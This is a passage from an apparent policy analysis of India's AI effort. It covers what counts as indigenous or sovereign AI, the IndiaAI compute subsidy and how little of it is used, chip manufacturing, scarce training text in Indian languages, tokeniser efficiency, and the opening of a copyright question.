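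Gnani.ai, which makes voice systems for businesses, is a clearer example of how officials use the term. The Mission supports its 14-billion-parameter speech model, which Puri describes as built on NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech models and datasets. *IndiaAI Mission* reported that in July 2026 the minister nevertheless included Gnani's speech-to-speech model among the "indigenous sovereign" proposals he described to Parliament. If Puri's description is right, a publicly funded model can start from American parameters and still be called indigenous. Gnani did much the same as Sarvam did with Mistral Small.

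### Three choices for a hospital

These differences matter when something goes wrong. Suppose an Indian hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records, and can choose among three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a foreign government or company could cut off at once | What it could cut off over years | What the hospital could inspect or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A foreign model over the internet | The whole service, as in June 2026 | The version the hospital has tested, and access to later ones | Its own instructions and the model's answers, but not the parameters |
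| (b) A Chinese open-weight model on Indian servers | Nothing that already runs | New versions from China; also new chips and software updates, if the servers use American processors | All the parameters, which it could test and retrain, but not the training data |
| (c) Sarvam 105B on NVIDIA processors in India | Nothing, if the hospital runs its own copy; possibly the service, if Sarvam hosts it through NVIDIA Cloud Functions | New chips and software updates, for the hospital and for Sarvam's training of later models | The same as (b), with an Indian company to question about the training data |

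The big difference is between the internet service and the two models that run on the hospital's own machines, which would keep working through a cutoff until the processors wore out. The hospital would then probably need American replacements. It could rely less on NVIDIA by using the smaller Sarvam 30B, which Sarvam has adapted to run on a MacBook, but it would still depend on an American company, Apple.

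Sarvam 105B is the better choice for oversight and future development. An Indian regulator can order Sarvam, but not a laboratory in Hangzhou, to explain where its data came from. Indian customers and the Indian government also have some influence over whether Sarvam makes another model and which languages it improves.

How a buyer accesses a model matters as much as which model it is. A hospital that uses Sarvam 105B through Sarvam's hosted service has less protection than one that runs a downloaded copy. Buyers who see "indigenous" on a tender document could easily miss this difference.

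### What people mean by sovereign AI

Officials often use "sovereign" where Jain and Thakur write "indigenous", and "sovereign" has at least as many meanings. The loosest definition comes from NVIDIA, which sells chips and software. Its guide for developers defines sovereign language models as those trained on a nation's own data, languages and cultural context, and doesn't include chips or software in the definition.

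EY's *Agentic AI report 2026* has a stricter definition: a nation's ability to design, develop and regulate AI with domestic infrastructure, national data and an indigenous workforce. Sarvam 105B meets it only if "domestic infrastructure" means machines located in India. If it means machines that India can make, no large Indian model qualifies.

Gateway House, a foreign policy think tank, says India aims to combine global innovation with local control. The policy researcher Maya Sherman argues in *Sovereign AI*, published in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, that no country is fully sovereign in AI. If so, sovereignty is a matter of degree. A government can divide its money among data, computing power, models and rules according to where extra spending adds the most independence, and use foreign technology wherever the benefit exceeds the risk.

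Jain and Thakur write in their conclusion that India is building indigenous capability "across the foundation-model stack", meaning the layers that an AI system needs, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top. They list shared access to computing power, collections of India-centric data and models, and several model-building efforts. This comes closest to Gateway House's hybrid, with Indian control over the upper layers and foreign technology underneath. The phrase alone sounds like EY's strict definition, but their list includes access to processors, not the ability to make them, and it leaves out training software.

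### A strict definition or a loose one

The best reason for a strict definition is public purchasing. Once the government prefers indigenous models, a supplier can briefly fine-tune a foreign model, give it an Indian name and offer it as indigenous. A strict definition gives the buyer grounds to reject it.

India already has a rule for judging how Indian a product is, but it fits AI models badly. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, "local content" in government purchasing is the share of a product's value that is not imported, and suppliers with at least half local content get the most preference. Sarvam made Sarvam-M by fine-tuning Mistral Small, a French model that was free to download. Read literally, the formula could count almost no imported content in Sarvam-M's parameters, while the cost of NVIDIA's processors would count against Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam trained from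 scratch. The formula could therefore rate Sarvam-M as the more Indian of the two. The firm later noted that a revision of the procurement order still had not fully settled how to calculate local content for software.

MeitY could write a separate rule for models, as it did something similar for cyber security products. Its *Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order 2019* (2019) covers those products and includes software in its definition.

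Security is the other reason for a strict definition. On 27 October 2026 Sarvam announced an agreement to build AI applications for the three armed services, with the aim that the AI layer is "built in India and deployed on sovereign infrastructure", according to Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). An army has good reason to worry about behaviour that a foreign developer put into a model, by accident or on purpose, and the Chinese slant in Sarvam-M's training answers shows that the worry is realistic. Requiring models to be trained from scratch would not be enough, because the slant came in through generated answers, and a team could train a new model on such answers too. A strict security rule would have to cover the training data as well as the parameters.

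The case for a loose definition is that meeting a strict one is slow and expensive. Fractal, an Indian analytics company, said it post-trained its 14-billion-parameter Fathom-R1 model for only $499, according to Analytics India Magazine. That figure excludes the pre-training, which somebody else had paid for. An article in Shaastra recommends adapting an existing model for narrow tasks, because the datasets for large models take so much time and money to build.

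A strict definition can also lead to weaker models. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) scored Sarvam 105B at 18 on its general index in April 2026, well above Sarvam-M's 8. But Mistral Small 4, a newer model from the family that Sarvam had stopped building on, scored 27, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 33. Although the index doesn't test Indian languages, where Sarvam's models are strongest, an Indian team that fine-tuned Mistral Small 4 or gpt-oss-120B would have started well ahead in general reasoning.

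International collaboration will make it harder to assign a nationality to a model. In March 2026 Sarvam joined NVIDIA, Mistral and others in a coalition that will pool data, computing power and expertise to develop open models, according to Business Today's *Nvidia ropes in Sarvam, Mistral, Perplexity in global ‘Nemotron Coalition’* (2026). A model that Sarvam derives from that work could have an Indian owner but combine French, American and Indian contributions in almost every other respect.

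No single definition suits a hospital, an army and a programme for training Indian engineers. A hospital mainly needs a copy it can keep running and a licence that nobody can withdraw. An army also needs to know where the parameters and the data came from. Only the training programme has a strong reason to insist on a model built from scratch, because it is paying for engineers to gain that experience. The government could ask every supplier to answer the six questions about ownership, location, parameters, data, tools and licence, and let each buyer decide which answers it requires.

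## Shared public computing power

Jain and Thakur put the IndiaAI Mission's computing budget at ₹4,563.36 crore over five years, about 44 per cent of its total. *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024) reported that the government meant this money to provide more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. The scheme nominally passed that target long ago, but its weak point is the use of those GPUs, which Jain and Thakur hardly discuss.

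### How the scheme works

Private data centre companies own the processors. IndiaAI, the unit of MeitY that runs the Mission, invites these companies to bid an hourly rental price for each type of GPU. The lowest bid, called the L1 rate, becomes the price at which the qualified companies supply that type. In the first round, which opened in August 2024, 19 companies bid and ten qualified, according to a February 2025 reply in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. They offered 18,693 GPUs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that 12,896 of those were H100s, the NVIDIA processor on which Sarvam trained its models.

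The IndiaAI Compute Portal, a government website, then lists the processors, and startups, small firms, universities, researchers and public bodies can apply there for time on them. Once IndiaAI approves a project, the project's team uses the machines over the internet without having to configure them, as Jain explained in December. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill and the user pays the rest, according to a minister's March reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025).

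Jain and Thakur give an average price of ₹65 an hour across all types of GPU after the subsidy. This roughly agrees with the March 2025 reply, which put the average L1 rate at ₹115, or ₹69 after a 40 per cent subsidy. Users who want to train a large model pay more. The table shows the lowest on-demand bids from the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), less a 40 per cent subsidy.

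| Processor | Lowest bid per hour | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L4 | ₹45 | ₹27 |
| NVIDIA L40S | ₹68 | ₹41 |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | ₹82 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| NVIDIA B200 SXM | ₹323 | ₹194 |

The H100 figure matches the one the minister gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house, in July 2025. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission* reports that he gave ₹92 as the H100 price and ₹65 as the average. Jain puts rates elsewhere in the world at more than ₹200 an hour, which is more than twice either price.

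### Counting the processors

The pool had over 38,000 GPUs by December 2025, according to Jain and Thakur, and more than 45,000 by June 2026, according to PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution Powering the Future* (2026). It has grown more slowly than ministers promised. *India to add 20,000 GPUs in a week* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 on 17 February 2026. Five weeks later, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) put the total at 38,231. Judging by the June figure, about 7,000 more had arrived by then.

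Officials count a GPU as "onboarded" when a company has committed it to the scheme, which can be well before anyone can use it. In June 2025, companies had installed only about 17,300 of the roughly 34,000 GPUs approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

The government is also buying its own machines. Jain mentioned a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications". In August 2026 the government told Parliament that it had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, a small addition to the rented pool.

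### What it costs to train Sarvam 105B

A standard rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, with two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion of its parameters on any one token, and Sarvam trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. The run therefore needed about 6 × 10^10 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

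An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training runs fall well short of that, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 35 per cent of the maximum, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take about 580,000 GPU-hours. At 20 per cent, it would take about a million.

Renting 580,000 GPU-hours costs about ₹3.8 crore at ₹65 an hour, or about ₹5.3 crore at the H100 price of ₹92. Either sum is tiny for a company that investors value in billions of dollars.

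Press reports describe much larger actual support for Sarvam. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from the data centre company Yotta, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore. The allocation was for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The analysis site veda.ng pointed out that these terms do not appear in the government's February 2026 reply to Parliament on the Mission's finances. They therefore rest on press reports, but they are consistent with each other. Running 4,096 GPUs for six months takes about 17.9 million GPU-hours, so the bill works out to ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the lowest bids for an H100.

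The bill is about 65 times the ₹3.8 crore estimate. Price accounts for a factor of about two, because the bill uses the full H100 rate of ₹138 and the estimate uses the subsidised average of ₹65. The rest comes from the number of hours, as Sarvam had about 31 times as many GPU-hours as the final run of its largest model needed. That run would have occupied the 4,096 processors for about six days.

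Much of the difference is normal. Before a final run, a team trains many small models to compare designs and data mixtures, and some runs fail. Sarvam also had its 30B model to train. Developers also use GPUs to generate and filter training text, and the later stages of training, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, can take a lot of computing. Some of the processors may have stood idle. Sarvam has not published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much time each of these took. But a budget based on the formula alone will be far too small.

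Even the full allocation is modest by international standards. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the final training run of Sarvam 105B comes to less than 1 per cent of that. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly 700 times as many as Sarvam's run. If all 38,000 processors in the Indian pool were H100s and worked together on one model for a year, at the same 35 per cent utilisation, they would do about 4 × 10^26. They can't, because the pool mixes many types of chip and is spread over the data centres of more than a dozen companies. India could use this pool to train several models of Sarvam's size each year, but not a frontier model.

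### Subsidy and equity

Accounts of how much the government pays towards the models it selected conflict:

- Jain, citing data from the Mission, wrote that support covers up to 25 per cent of a team's compute costs, and that 40 per cent of the support is a grant and 60 per cent is equity.
- Free Press Journal reported that the government covers up to 40 per cent of GPU costs for selected companies.
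- Outlook Business quoted a person familiar with the scheme who said that foundation models get a 100 per cent subsidy, while other work gets 40 per cent.

The Sarvam figures are consistent with a 40 per cent subsidy, since ₹98.68 crore is 40 per cent of ₹246.71 crore. They also fit a combination of Jain's account and Outlook Business's, in which the state pays the whole bill, with 40 per cent as a grant and the remaining ₹148 crore in return for equity.

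The reported stake gives this reading some support. According to Free Press Journal, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares. The newspaper, citing The Economic Times, expected them to convert into a stake of 1 to 2 per cent during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. At roughly ₹100 to the dollar, that stake would be worth ₹150 crore to ₹300 crore. The ₹98.68 crore alone would buy only about 0.7 per cent at that valuation, while ₹148 crore would buy about 1 per cent. This is only suggestive, because debentures often convert at a discount, which would raise the percentage. MeitY could clear the matter up by publishing the contract.

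An official told The Economic Times that the government's support must be reflected in some form of "value capture". This is reasonable, because taxpayers who paid for Sarvam's early computing will get something back if the company becomes very valuable. But a holding of 1 or 2 per cent gives the government almost no control. The other investors in the round had already put in $234 million, and some of them, such as Bessemer Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, are American. The stake alone would not let the government stop a sale to a foreign buyer or require Sarvam to keep its next model open. The government would need to write such conditions into the support agreement.

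Equity also suits some recipients better than others. A university consortium such as BharatGen may have no shares to offer, and the founder of a small company may not want the state as a shareholder. Jain's account does not cover these cases.

### How much of the pool is in use

Jain and Thakur measure the scheme's reach by counting users. By January 2026 IndiaAI had registered 305 of them:

| Type of user | Number |
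|---|---|
| Researchers and academic institutions | 114 |
| Government entities | 58 |
| Startups and small and medium firms | 47 |
| Early-stage startups | 36 |
| Students | 32 |
| Early-stage researchers | 10 |
| IndiaAI Fellows | 8 |

The white paper presents these numbers as proof that the scheme is reaching both "established institutions and emerging innovators". But a registered user may have run a thousand GPUs for a month or none at all. Of the 190 projects the government had approved by late March 2026, 78 came from government bodies and only 27 from academia, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*. The categories for users and projects may not match exactly, but academics seem to sign up far more often than they get a project approved.

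GPU-hours are a better measure than the number of GPUs. By July 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*. That is 2.8 per cent of the roughly 333 million hours a pool of 38,000 GPUs could supply in a year. The average is about 39,000 hours per project, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months, which is useful for a university laboratory. But the total for all 237 projects is only about 16 times what the final run of Sarvam 105B needed.

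The official total of 9.3 million hours probably leaves out the companies building large models. It cannot include all of Sarvam's reported allocation, which is 17.9 million hours. Ministers told Parliament that the government had "sanctioned" the 9.3 million hours, while PIB wrote in August that projects had "accessed" them. If "accessed" is accurate, the total could include hours Sarvam used, but only if Sarvam used less than about half of its allocation. Adding Sarvam's full allocation would raise the total to about 8 per cent of a year's capacity.

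Press reports from early 2026 suggest heavier use than that, though still low. On 4 March, days before the white paper came out, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users were using only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal. veda.ng relays more detailed figures that The Economic Times took from a letter IndiaAI sent to suppliers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22 per cent of those committed. At that rate, users would use 9.3 million hours in about 52 days, which is another reason to think the official total omits the biggest users.

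Telecomlive blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and the finances of the companies that wanted to use the processors. Even after the 40 per cent subsidy, a research group has to pay about ₹5.3 lakh to use eight H100s for 30 days, which is a lot for many Indian university departments. The government could offer small projects a limited number of free hours, at little real cost to the country because so many processors are idle.

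Low use also means low spending. If the state pays around ₹46 of each GPU-hour (40 per cent of ₹115), its share of the 9.3 million sanctioned hours is about ₹43 crore, or less than 1 per cent of the money set aside for computing. veda.ng found that by 9 February 2026 IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore for all its work, 3.9 per cent of the Mission's outlay. Critics who say that the government spends too much on GPUs are mostly criticising planned spending, since the government has released very little of the money.

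### The change of terms in October 2026

The suppliers bought their processors expecting Indian customers, but have had too few. On 12 October 2026 Business Standard reported that the government was likely to encourage them to sell capacity to customers anywhere at commercial rates. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told the newspaper. The suppliers had asked for this, and the official said the sales would keep them profitable until Indian demand picked up.

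Renting spare GPUs to foreign customers makes sense for the suppliers, since an idle GPU loses value every month. It is a little awkward for the Mission, whose scheme to relieve a shortage of computing power in India now has a surplus to export. It could also make GPUs harder for Indian users to get, because a foreign customer who pays the full commercial rate and signs for two years is more attractive to a supplier than a startup that needs the same machines for six weeks at a subsidised price. Business Standard does not mention any rule that would give Indian applicants priority.

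In a new bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and allocate the hours to approved users as they apply. This change will shift the cost of idle processors from the suppliers to the government.

Running ten thousand GPUs for five years would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the Mission's entire allocation for computing. This assumes 438 million GPU-hours at the average L1 rate of ₹115 an hour. The actual price depends on which chips the companies offer. The official quoted by Business Standard gave examples from ₹57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 to ₹168 for AMD's MI300X. The government would also recover part of the money if users come, but so far they have not.

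Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, compares GPUs to stoves and data to ingredients, and argues that India is buying stoves that will get cheaper without its help. This objection fits the scheme's new terms better than the old. Under the original terms, the state bought hardly any GPUs. It paid part of the rent for the hours people used, and could benefit from falling prices at the next round of bids. A five-year commitment under the new terms exposes it to the loss Sahdev describes, because a processor that is good value in 2026 may be poor value by 2031. The argument for committing anyway is that suppliers will not build new capacity without a guaranteed customer, but this is hard to accept until demand grows, because most of the existing pool is idle.

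### Imported processors

Jain and Thakur address the origin of the processors in one sentence, writing that the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's programme for a domestic chip industry, reinforces the compute scheme by improving the "long-term availability of AI hardware". MeitY was more direct, stating in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* dates the ministry's statement to 25 March 2026, shortly after the white paper appeared.

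The ministry did not name the country, but it must mean Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's leading processors. American companies (NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Amazon) designed every processor on the May 2025 price list, so an American ban on new sales would stop the pool from growing.

The Semiconductor Mission is far larger than the IndiaAI Mission. Its first phase had an outlay of ₹76,000 crore. On 15 July 2026 the Cabinet approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, with ₹1,27,500 crore, about 28 times the allocation for AI computing. The money is for chip design, machines and materials, factories, packaging, research, and training.

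In the first phase, the government has approved 12 plants, and three of them, owned by Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi, began commercial production between February and July 2026, according to PIB's *Cabinet briefing* (2026). But these three do packaging, which means they connect finished chips and seal them in protective cases. Only one of the 12 is a silicon fab, a factory that makes ordinary chips from raw silicon wafers. Tata is building it at Dholera in Gujarat.

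PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* gives 2028 as the date for commissioning the country's first fab and describes India's starting point as the 28 to 110 nanometre "nodes". A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same area. The 28-nanometre generation entered mass production around 2011, and nobody could make a competitive AI training processor on it or the older nodes. TSMC makes the H100, which dates from 2022, on a 5-nanometre-generation process. Chips from the older generations are still in great demand for cars, appliances, power supplies and telecoms equipment, which are the markets PMIndia lists for the approved plants.

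Semicon 2.0 can support research into more advanced nodes and help pay for a fab that uses them, if a company with the technology applies, but this would take a long time. India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0* states that companies can apply for three years after the guidelines come out, and that the government will pay its share of each project over six years. A fab approved near the end of that window, around 2029, would still be receiving support in 2035. The official roadmap aims to place India among the leading semiconductor nations by the same year, according to Construction World's *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 Accelerates Domestic Chip Capacity*, but it includes advanced nodes only as a target.

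Chip design could bring results sooner. The government is funding 24 chip design projects and has given 105 startups and small firms access to professional design software. Their work includes chips for AI systems. An Indian company could design an AI processor and pay TSMC to make it, as NVIDIA does. India would then depend less on American chip companies, but it would still rely on a factory in Taiwan and probably on American design software. The company would also have to persuade developers to switch from NVIDIA's programming tools, which may be harder than designing the chip.

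Packaging is the other area where Semicon 2.0 could help within a few years. AI processors need advanced packaging to connect them to stacks of very fast memory, and the programme aims to bring some of the most advanced methods to India. An Indian plant could do this work, but only with chips made by another manufacturer.

Sahdev estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and nearly worthless after about eight. The processors that suppliers installed in 2025 will therefore need replacing by about 2033, before any advanced chip factory in India is likely to be producing in volume. India will have to import at least one more generation of AI chips, and probably two.

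Diplomacy gives some protection, but how much is uncertain. India joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on chip supply chains, in February 2026, but membership did not protect Indian users from the June cutoff. For the next several years the surest protection is the processors already in Indian data centres, including idle ones. In an emergency the government could direct that idle capacity to hospitals, ministries and model builders, provided suppliers had not already promised it to customers abroad. It could ask suppliers for the right to recall capacity in return for letting them sell it overseas.

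## Training data in Indian languages and the copyright question

Sarvam trained its 105B model on about 12 trillion tokens, and no published collection in any Indian language comes close to that size. Jain and Thakur call data "the fuel for AI" but give it only about a page. Training a model on Odia requires machine-readable Odia text and the right to use it. For most of the 22 scheduled languages, the shortage of text is the bigger obstacle, but the government's most detailed proposal is about the right to use text.

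### Why there is so little text

AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, released one of the largest open collections, Sangraha, in 2024. It covers all the scheduled languages and has about 251 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of what Sarvam used. The team checked the sources of only about 64 billion tokens, a fifth of which are in English. Hindi has about 12.6 billion checked tokens and Odia about 1.2 billion. Santali, which more than seven million people speak, has about 300,000, roughly the length of two or three novels.

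Text in Indian languages is scarce partly because educated Indians do so much of their writing in English. The higher courts, most universities and most large companies work in it. When people chat in Hindi, they often type it in Roman letters with no settled spelling, so "no" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". A program that sorts web pages by script will not recognize any of the three as Hindi. Writers of some languages also use several scripts, which divides an already small supply of text. Santali writers use Ol Chiki, a script invented for the language in the 1920s, and Devanagari, Bengali and Odia letters.

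A lot of text exists only on paper, or in files that display correctly but don't yield usable text to a program. Many older Indian documents use fonts that store each letter under an arbitrary code, so extracting the text produces nonsense. The white paper's own PDF has a similar fault, although it is in English. The word "Table" above the list of contents is extracted as "7DEOH".

### What builders do about it

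The obvious way to turn printed text into training data is to scan the pages and convert the images to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Even if the software reads 98 per cent of characters correctly, it gets about one in ten five-character words wrong. A model trained on the text also learns the misspellings.

Machine translation is much cheaper. About 162 billion of Sangraha's tokens, nearly two thirds of the total, come from English Wikimedia text that AI4Bharat translated into 14 Indian languages and also wrote out in Roman letters. A model can learn plenty of Tamil grammar and vocabulary from such text, but what it learns about the world comes from English Wikipedia's editors, who have written far more about English football than about harvest festivals in Odisha. Translation therefore helps with the white paper's linguistic complaint about foreign models but does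 little about its cultural one.

Builders also use other models to write new text. Sarvam AI reports that it "invested significantly in synthetic data generation pipelines" for every category of its training data. It also says that a substantial part of the training budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but does not give the share. If, for illustration, they had received a tenth of the 12 trillion tokens, that would be 1.2 trillion, nearly five times the whole of Sangraha. Sarvam would then have had to find far more text than AI4Bharat did, repeat what it had or generate the rest. Generated text carries over the opinions and mistakes of the model that wrote it, and Sarvam found such slanted answers in the training data for Sarvam-M.

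Recorded speech is the last resort as a source of training text for languages that people speak far more than they write. AI4Bharat's IndicVoices project recorded 7,348 hours from about 16,000 people in all 22 languages. At roughly 8,000 words an hour, a full transcript would contain about 59 million words, which is negligible for training a large model. But forty hours of transcribed Santali conversation would match all the checked Santali text in Sangraha. Recording is slow and expensive because the project has to find speakers in many districts, get their consent to use their personal data, and pay people to transcribe the audio.

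OCR, translation and text generation are cheap ways to produce training data, but they work worst for the languages that need it most, because they require software that already handles the language well. They multiply the data available in Hindi and Bengali but add little in Bodo or Dogri. Recording speakers doesn't require such software, and a government that wants all 22 languages in its models will probably have to pay for many recordings.

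### AIKosh

The IndiaAI Mission is addressing the shortage through its sharing platform, AIKosh, which includes a sandbox, a protected workspace where developers can test models. In July 2025 AIKosh held 1,400 datasets and 217 models from more than 34 organisations, according to *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper on copyright from a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). By February 2026 it held over 10,021 datasets and 279 models in 20 sectors, according to Jain and Thakur.

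The number of datasets on AIKosh grew sevenfold in seven months, while the number of models grew by 29 per cent. The 8,600 added datasets are too many to have all been created in that time. The government designed AIKosh to bring in the contents of existing data platforms, so much of the growth probably came from connecting catalogues that were already public.

The count is also a poor guide to what a model builder can use. A dataset might be a table of rainfall by district, a folder of crop photographs or a billion words of Marathi, and each counts as one. If all 10,021 datasets held a million tokens of text each, about as much as ten novels, the platform would hold 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 12 trillion Sarvam used. In many of the 20 sectors, data is mostly numbers and images, so only a small part of AIKosh is likely to be useful for pre-training.

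It is more useful for later stages. A few thousand good question-and-answer pairs on crop disease can noticeably improve a fine-tuned model, and Jain and Thakur point out that testing needs data too. Access is another limit. DPIIT describes it as "permission-based", meaning contributors decide who may download their data. This makes a hospital or ministry more willing to contribute, but a developer who wants to combine 500 datasets may need many separate approvals.

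Jain and Thakur name two contributions to large-scale training: the EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus from Soket AI, one of the first four teams the Mission selected, and Triveni from IIT Gandhinagar. These are the right kind of resource, but the white paper gives only their names. A developer would want to know how many tokens each has per language, how much of the text is translated or generated, how much of it duplicates Sangraha, and what the licence allows. MeitY could ask every contributor of text for this information and publish the totals by language. Those totals would measure progress far better than the number of datasets does.

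### How a tokeniser cuts Hindi

Even when the text exists, a model may process it inefficiently. A model reads text as tokens rather than letters or words, and before training it, developers build a tokeniser to split text into these tokens. The usual method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new piece, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 pieces. If the sample is mostly English, nearly all the merges form pieces of English text, and common English words become single tokens.

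A tokeniser of this kind cuts the sentence "The water is clean" into four tokens, one per word. The Hindi version, पानी साफ है (*pānī sāf hai*), has three words and nine characters, counting vowel signs. Computers store each Devanagari character as three bytes, so the sentence takes 27 bytes without the spaces. The number of tokens depends on how much Hindi was in the sample. The table is a simplified illustration, not the output of any particular product.

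| What the tokeniser learned of Hindi | How it cuts पानी ("water") | Tokens for the whole sentence | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 separate bytes | 27 | 9 |
| Single characters | प + ा + न + ी | 9 | 3 |
| Common words | पानी | 3 | 1 |

The last column shows fertility, the average number of tokens a tokeniser needs per word, so lower is better. Fertility works well for comparing two tokenisers on the same language but less well for comparing languages, because a single Malayalam word can express what takes four or five words in English. Counting the tokens needed for the same sentence in each language is a fairer comparison. Here, a tokeniser with only single characters in its vocabulary needs nine tokens for the Hindi and four for the English, a ratio of 2.25.

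An answer that takes 400 tokens in English takes 900 in Hindi. Most providers charge by the token, so the Hindi answer costs 2.25 times as much. It also takes longer, because models write one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, the English answer takes 8 seconds and the Hindi answer takes 18. A model's context, the number of tokens it can consider at once, is also limited. If a 300-page report in English just fills it, only about 133 pages of the same report in Hindi will fit.

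The penalty also affects model builders, because the computing needed for training rises in proportion to the number of tokens. A team with a fixed allocation of GPU-hours can train on less than half as much Hindi text as it could if Hindi were as compact as English. Token counts can also be misleading, since a bad tokeniser makes a small corpus look large.

The newest tokenisers from large foreign companies handle Hindi much better than the middle row of the table shows, because the web has a fair amount of Hindi text. Odia, Santali and Manipuri fare worse because they make up so little of the sample that a tokeniser rarely merges their characters. The languages with the least text therefore tend to be the most expensive to process.

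### Two remedies

Sarvam AI designed its tokeniser for all 22 scheduled languages, across 12 scripts. By the company's measurements, it uses fewer tokens per word on Indian text than other open-source tokenisers, with the largest gains in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Sarvam also reports that, on H100s, its 30B model produces three to six times as much text per processor as Qwen3, a comparable Chinese model. It puts the further improvement for Indian languages, once the tokeniser is included, at up to ten times. The tenfold figure is the company's best case and combines the effects of the tokeniser and of faster software for running the model.

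Adding languages to a tokeniser makes the model larger, because each piece in the vocabulary needs its own set of parameters, often several thousand. This hardly matters in a model of 105 billion parameters, but a vocabulary large enough for 12 scripts could take up a quarter or more of a model of 2 billion. That is a drawback for the small language models that the white paper favours.

IndicShift, a method from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, avoids some of this by giving Indian scripts a shared alphabet. It maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to 350 letters, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Chariot, one of the Mission's first four teams, released IndicShift as open source in November 2026 along with its first models.

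The idea works because most Indian scripts descend from Brahmi and have matching letters in different shapes. The word for water is पाणी in Marathi, પાણી in Gujarati and ਪਾਣੀ in Punjabi, and all three consist of the same four characters, *p*, *ā*, *ṇ* and *ī*. An ordinary tokeniser needs three vocabulary entries for them, and a model has to learn separately that each one means water. Converting them to shared letters turns them into the same string, so one entry is enough, and what the model learns from plentiful Marathi text can help it with scarcer Punjabi. When the model answers, software converts the letters back into the right script.

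The scripts share only some of their letters. The twelve scripts have 1,012 characters in total, or about 84 each, so 350 letters are roughly four scripts' worth. Partial overlap is expected because Ol Chiki and the Perso-Arabic script of Urdu and Kashmiri do not descend from Brahmi, and their letters have few exact counterparts in the other scripts.

IANS, citing the ministry's statement, reports that Chariot's method produces up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser. It also reports a 5 to 8 per cent improvement in performance on Indian languages for the same amount of computing, with no loss in English or code. The 2.5 figure is for the most favourable case, which is more likely to be Odia than Hindi. The comparison also depends on which OpenAI tokeniser Chariot chose, since the newer ones handle Indian scripts much better. The 5 to 8 per cent gain is modest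 but valuable because it requires no extra processors or data. Other Indian teams can use the method only when they train a new model, because a finished model can process only the tokens it was trained on.

### Whether Indian law allows training

The Copyright Act of 1957 gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, including by storing it. A developer training a model copies a work several times while downloading it, converting it to plain text, moving it to fast storage and feeding it to the model in batches. Developers argue that copyright protects expression and not facts or patterns, and that a model learns only statistical relationships between words. This argument defends the model's parameters better than it defends the copies made during training.

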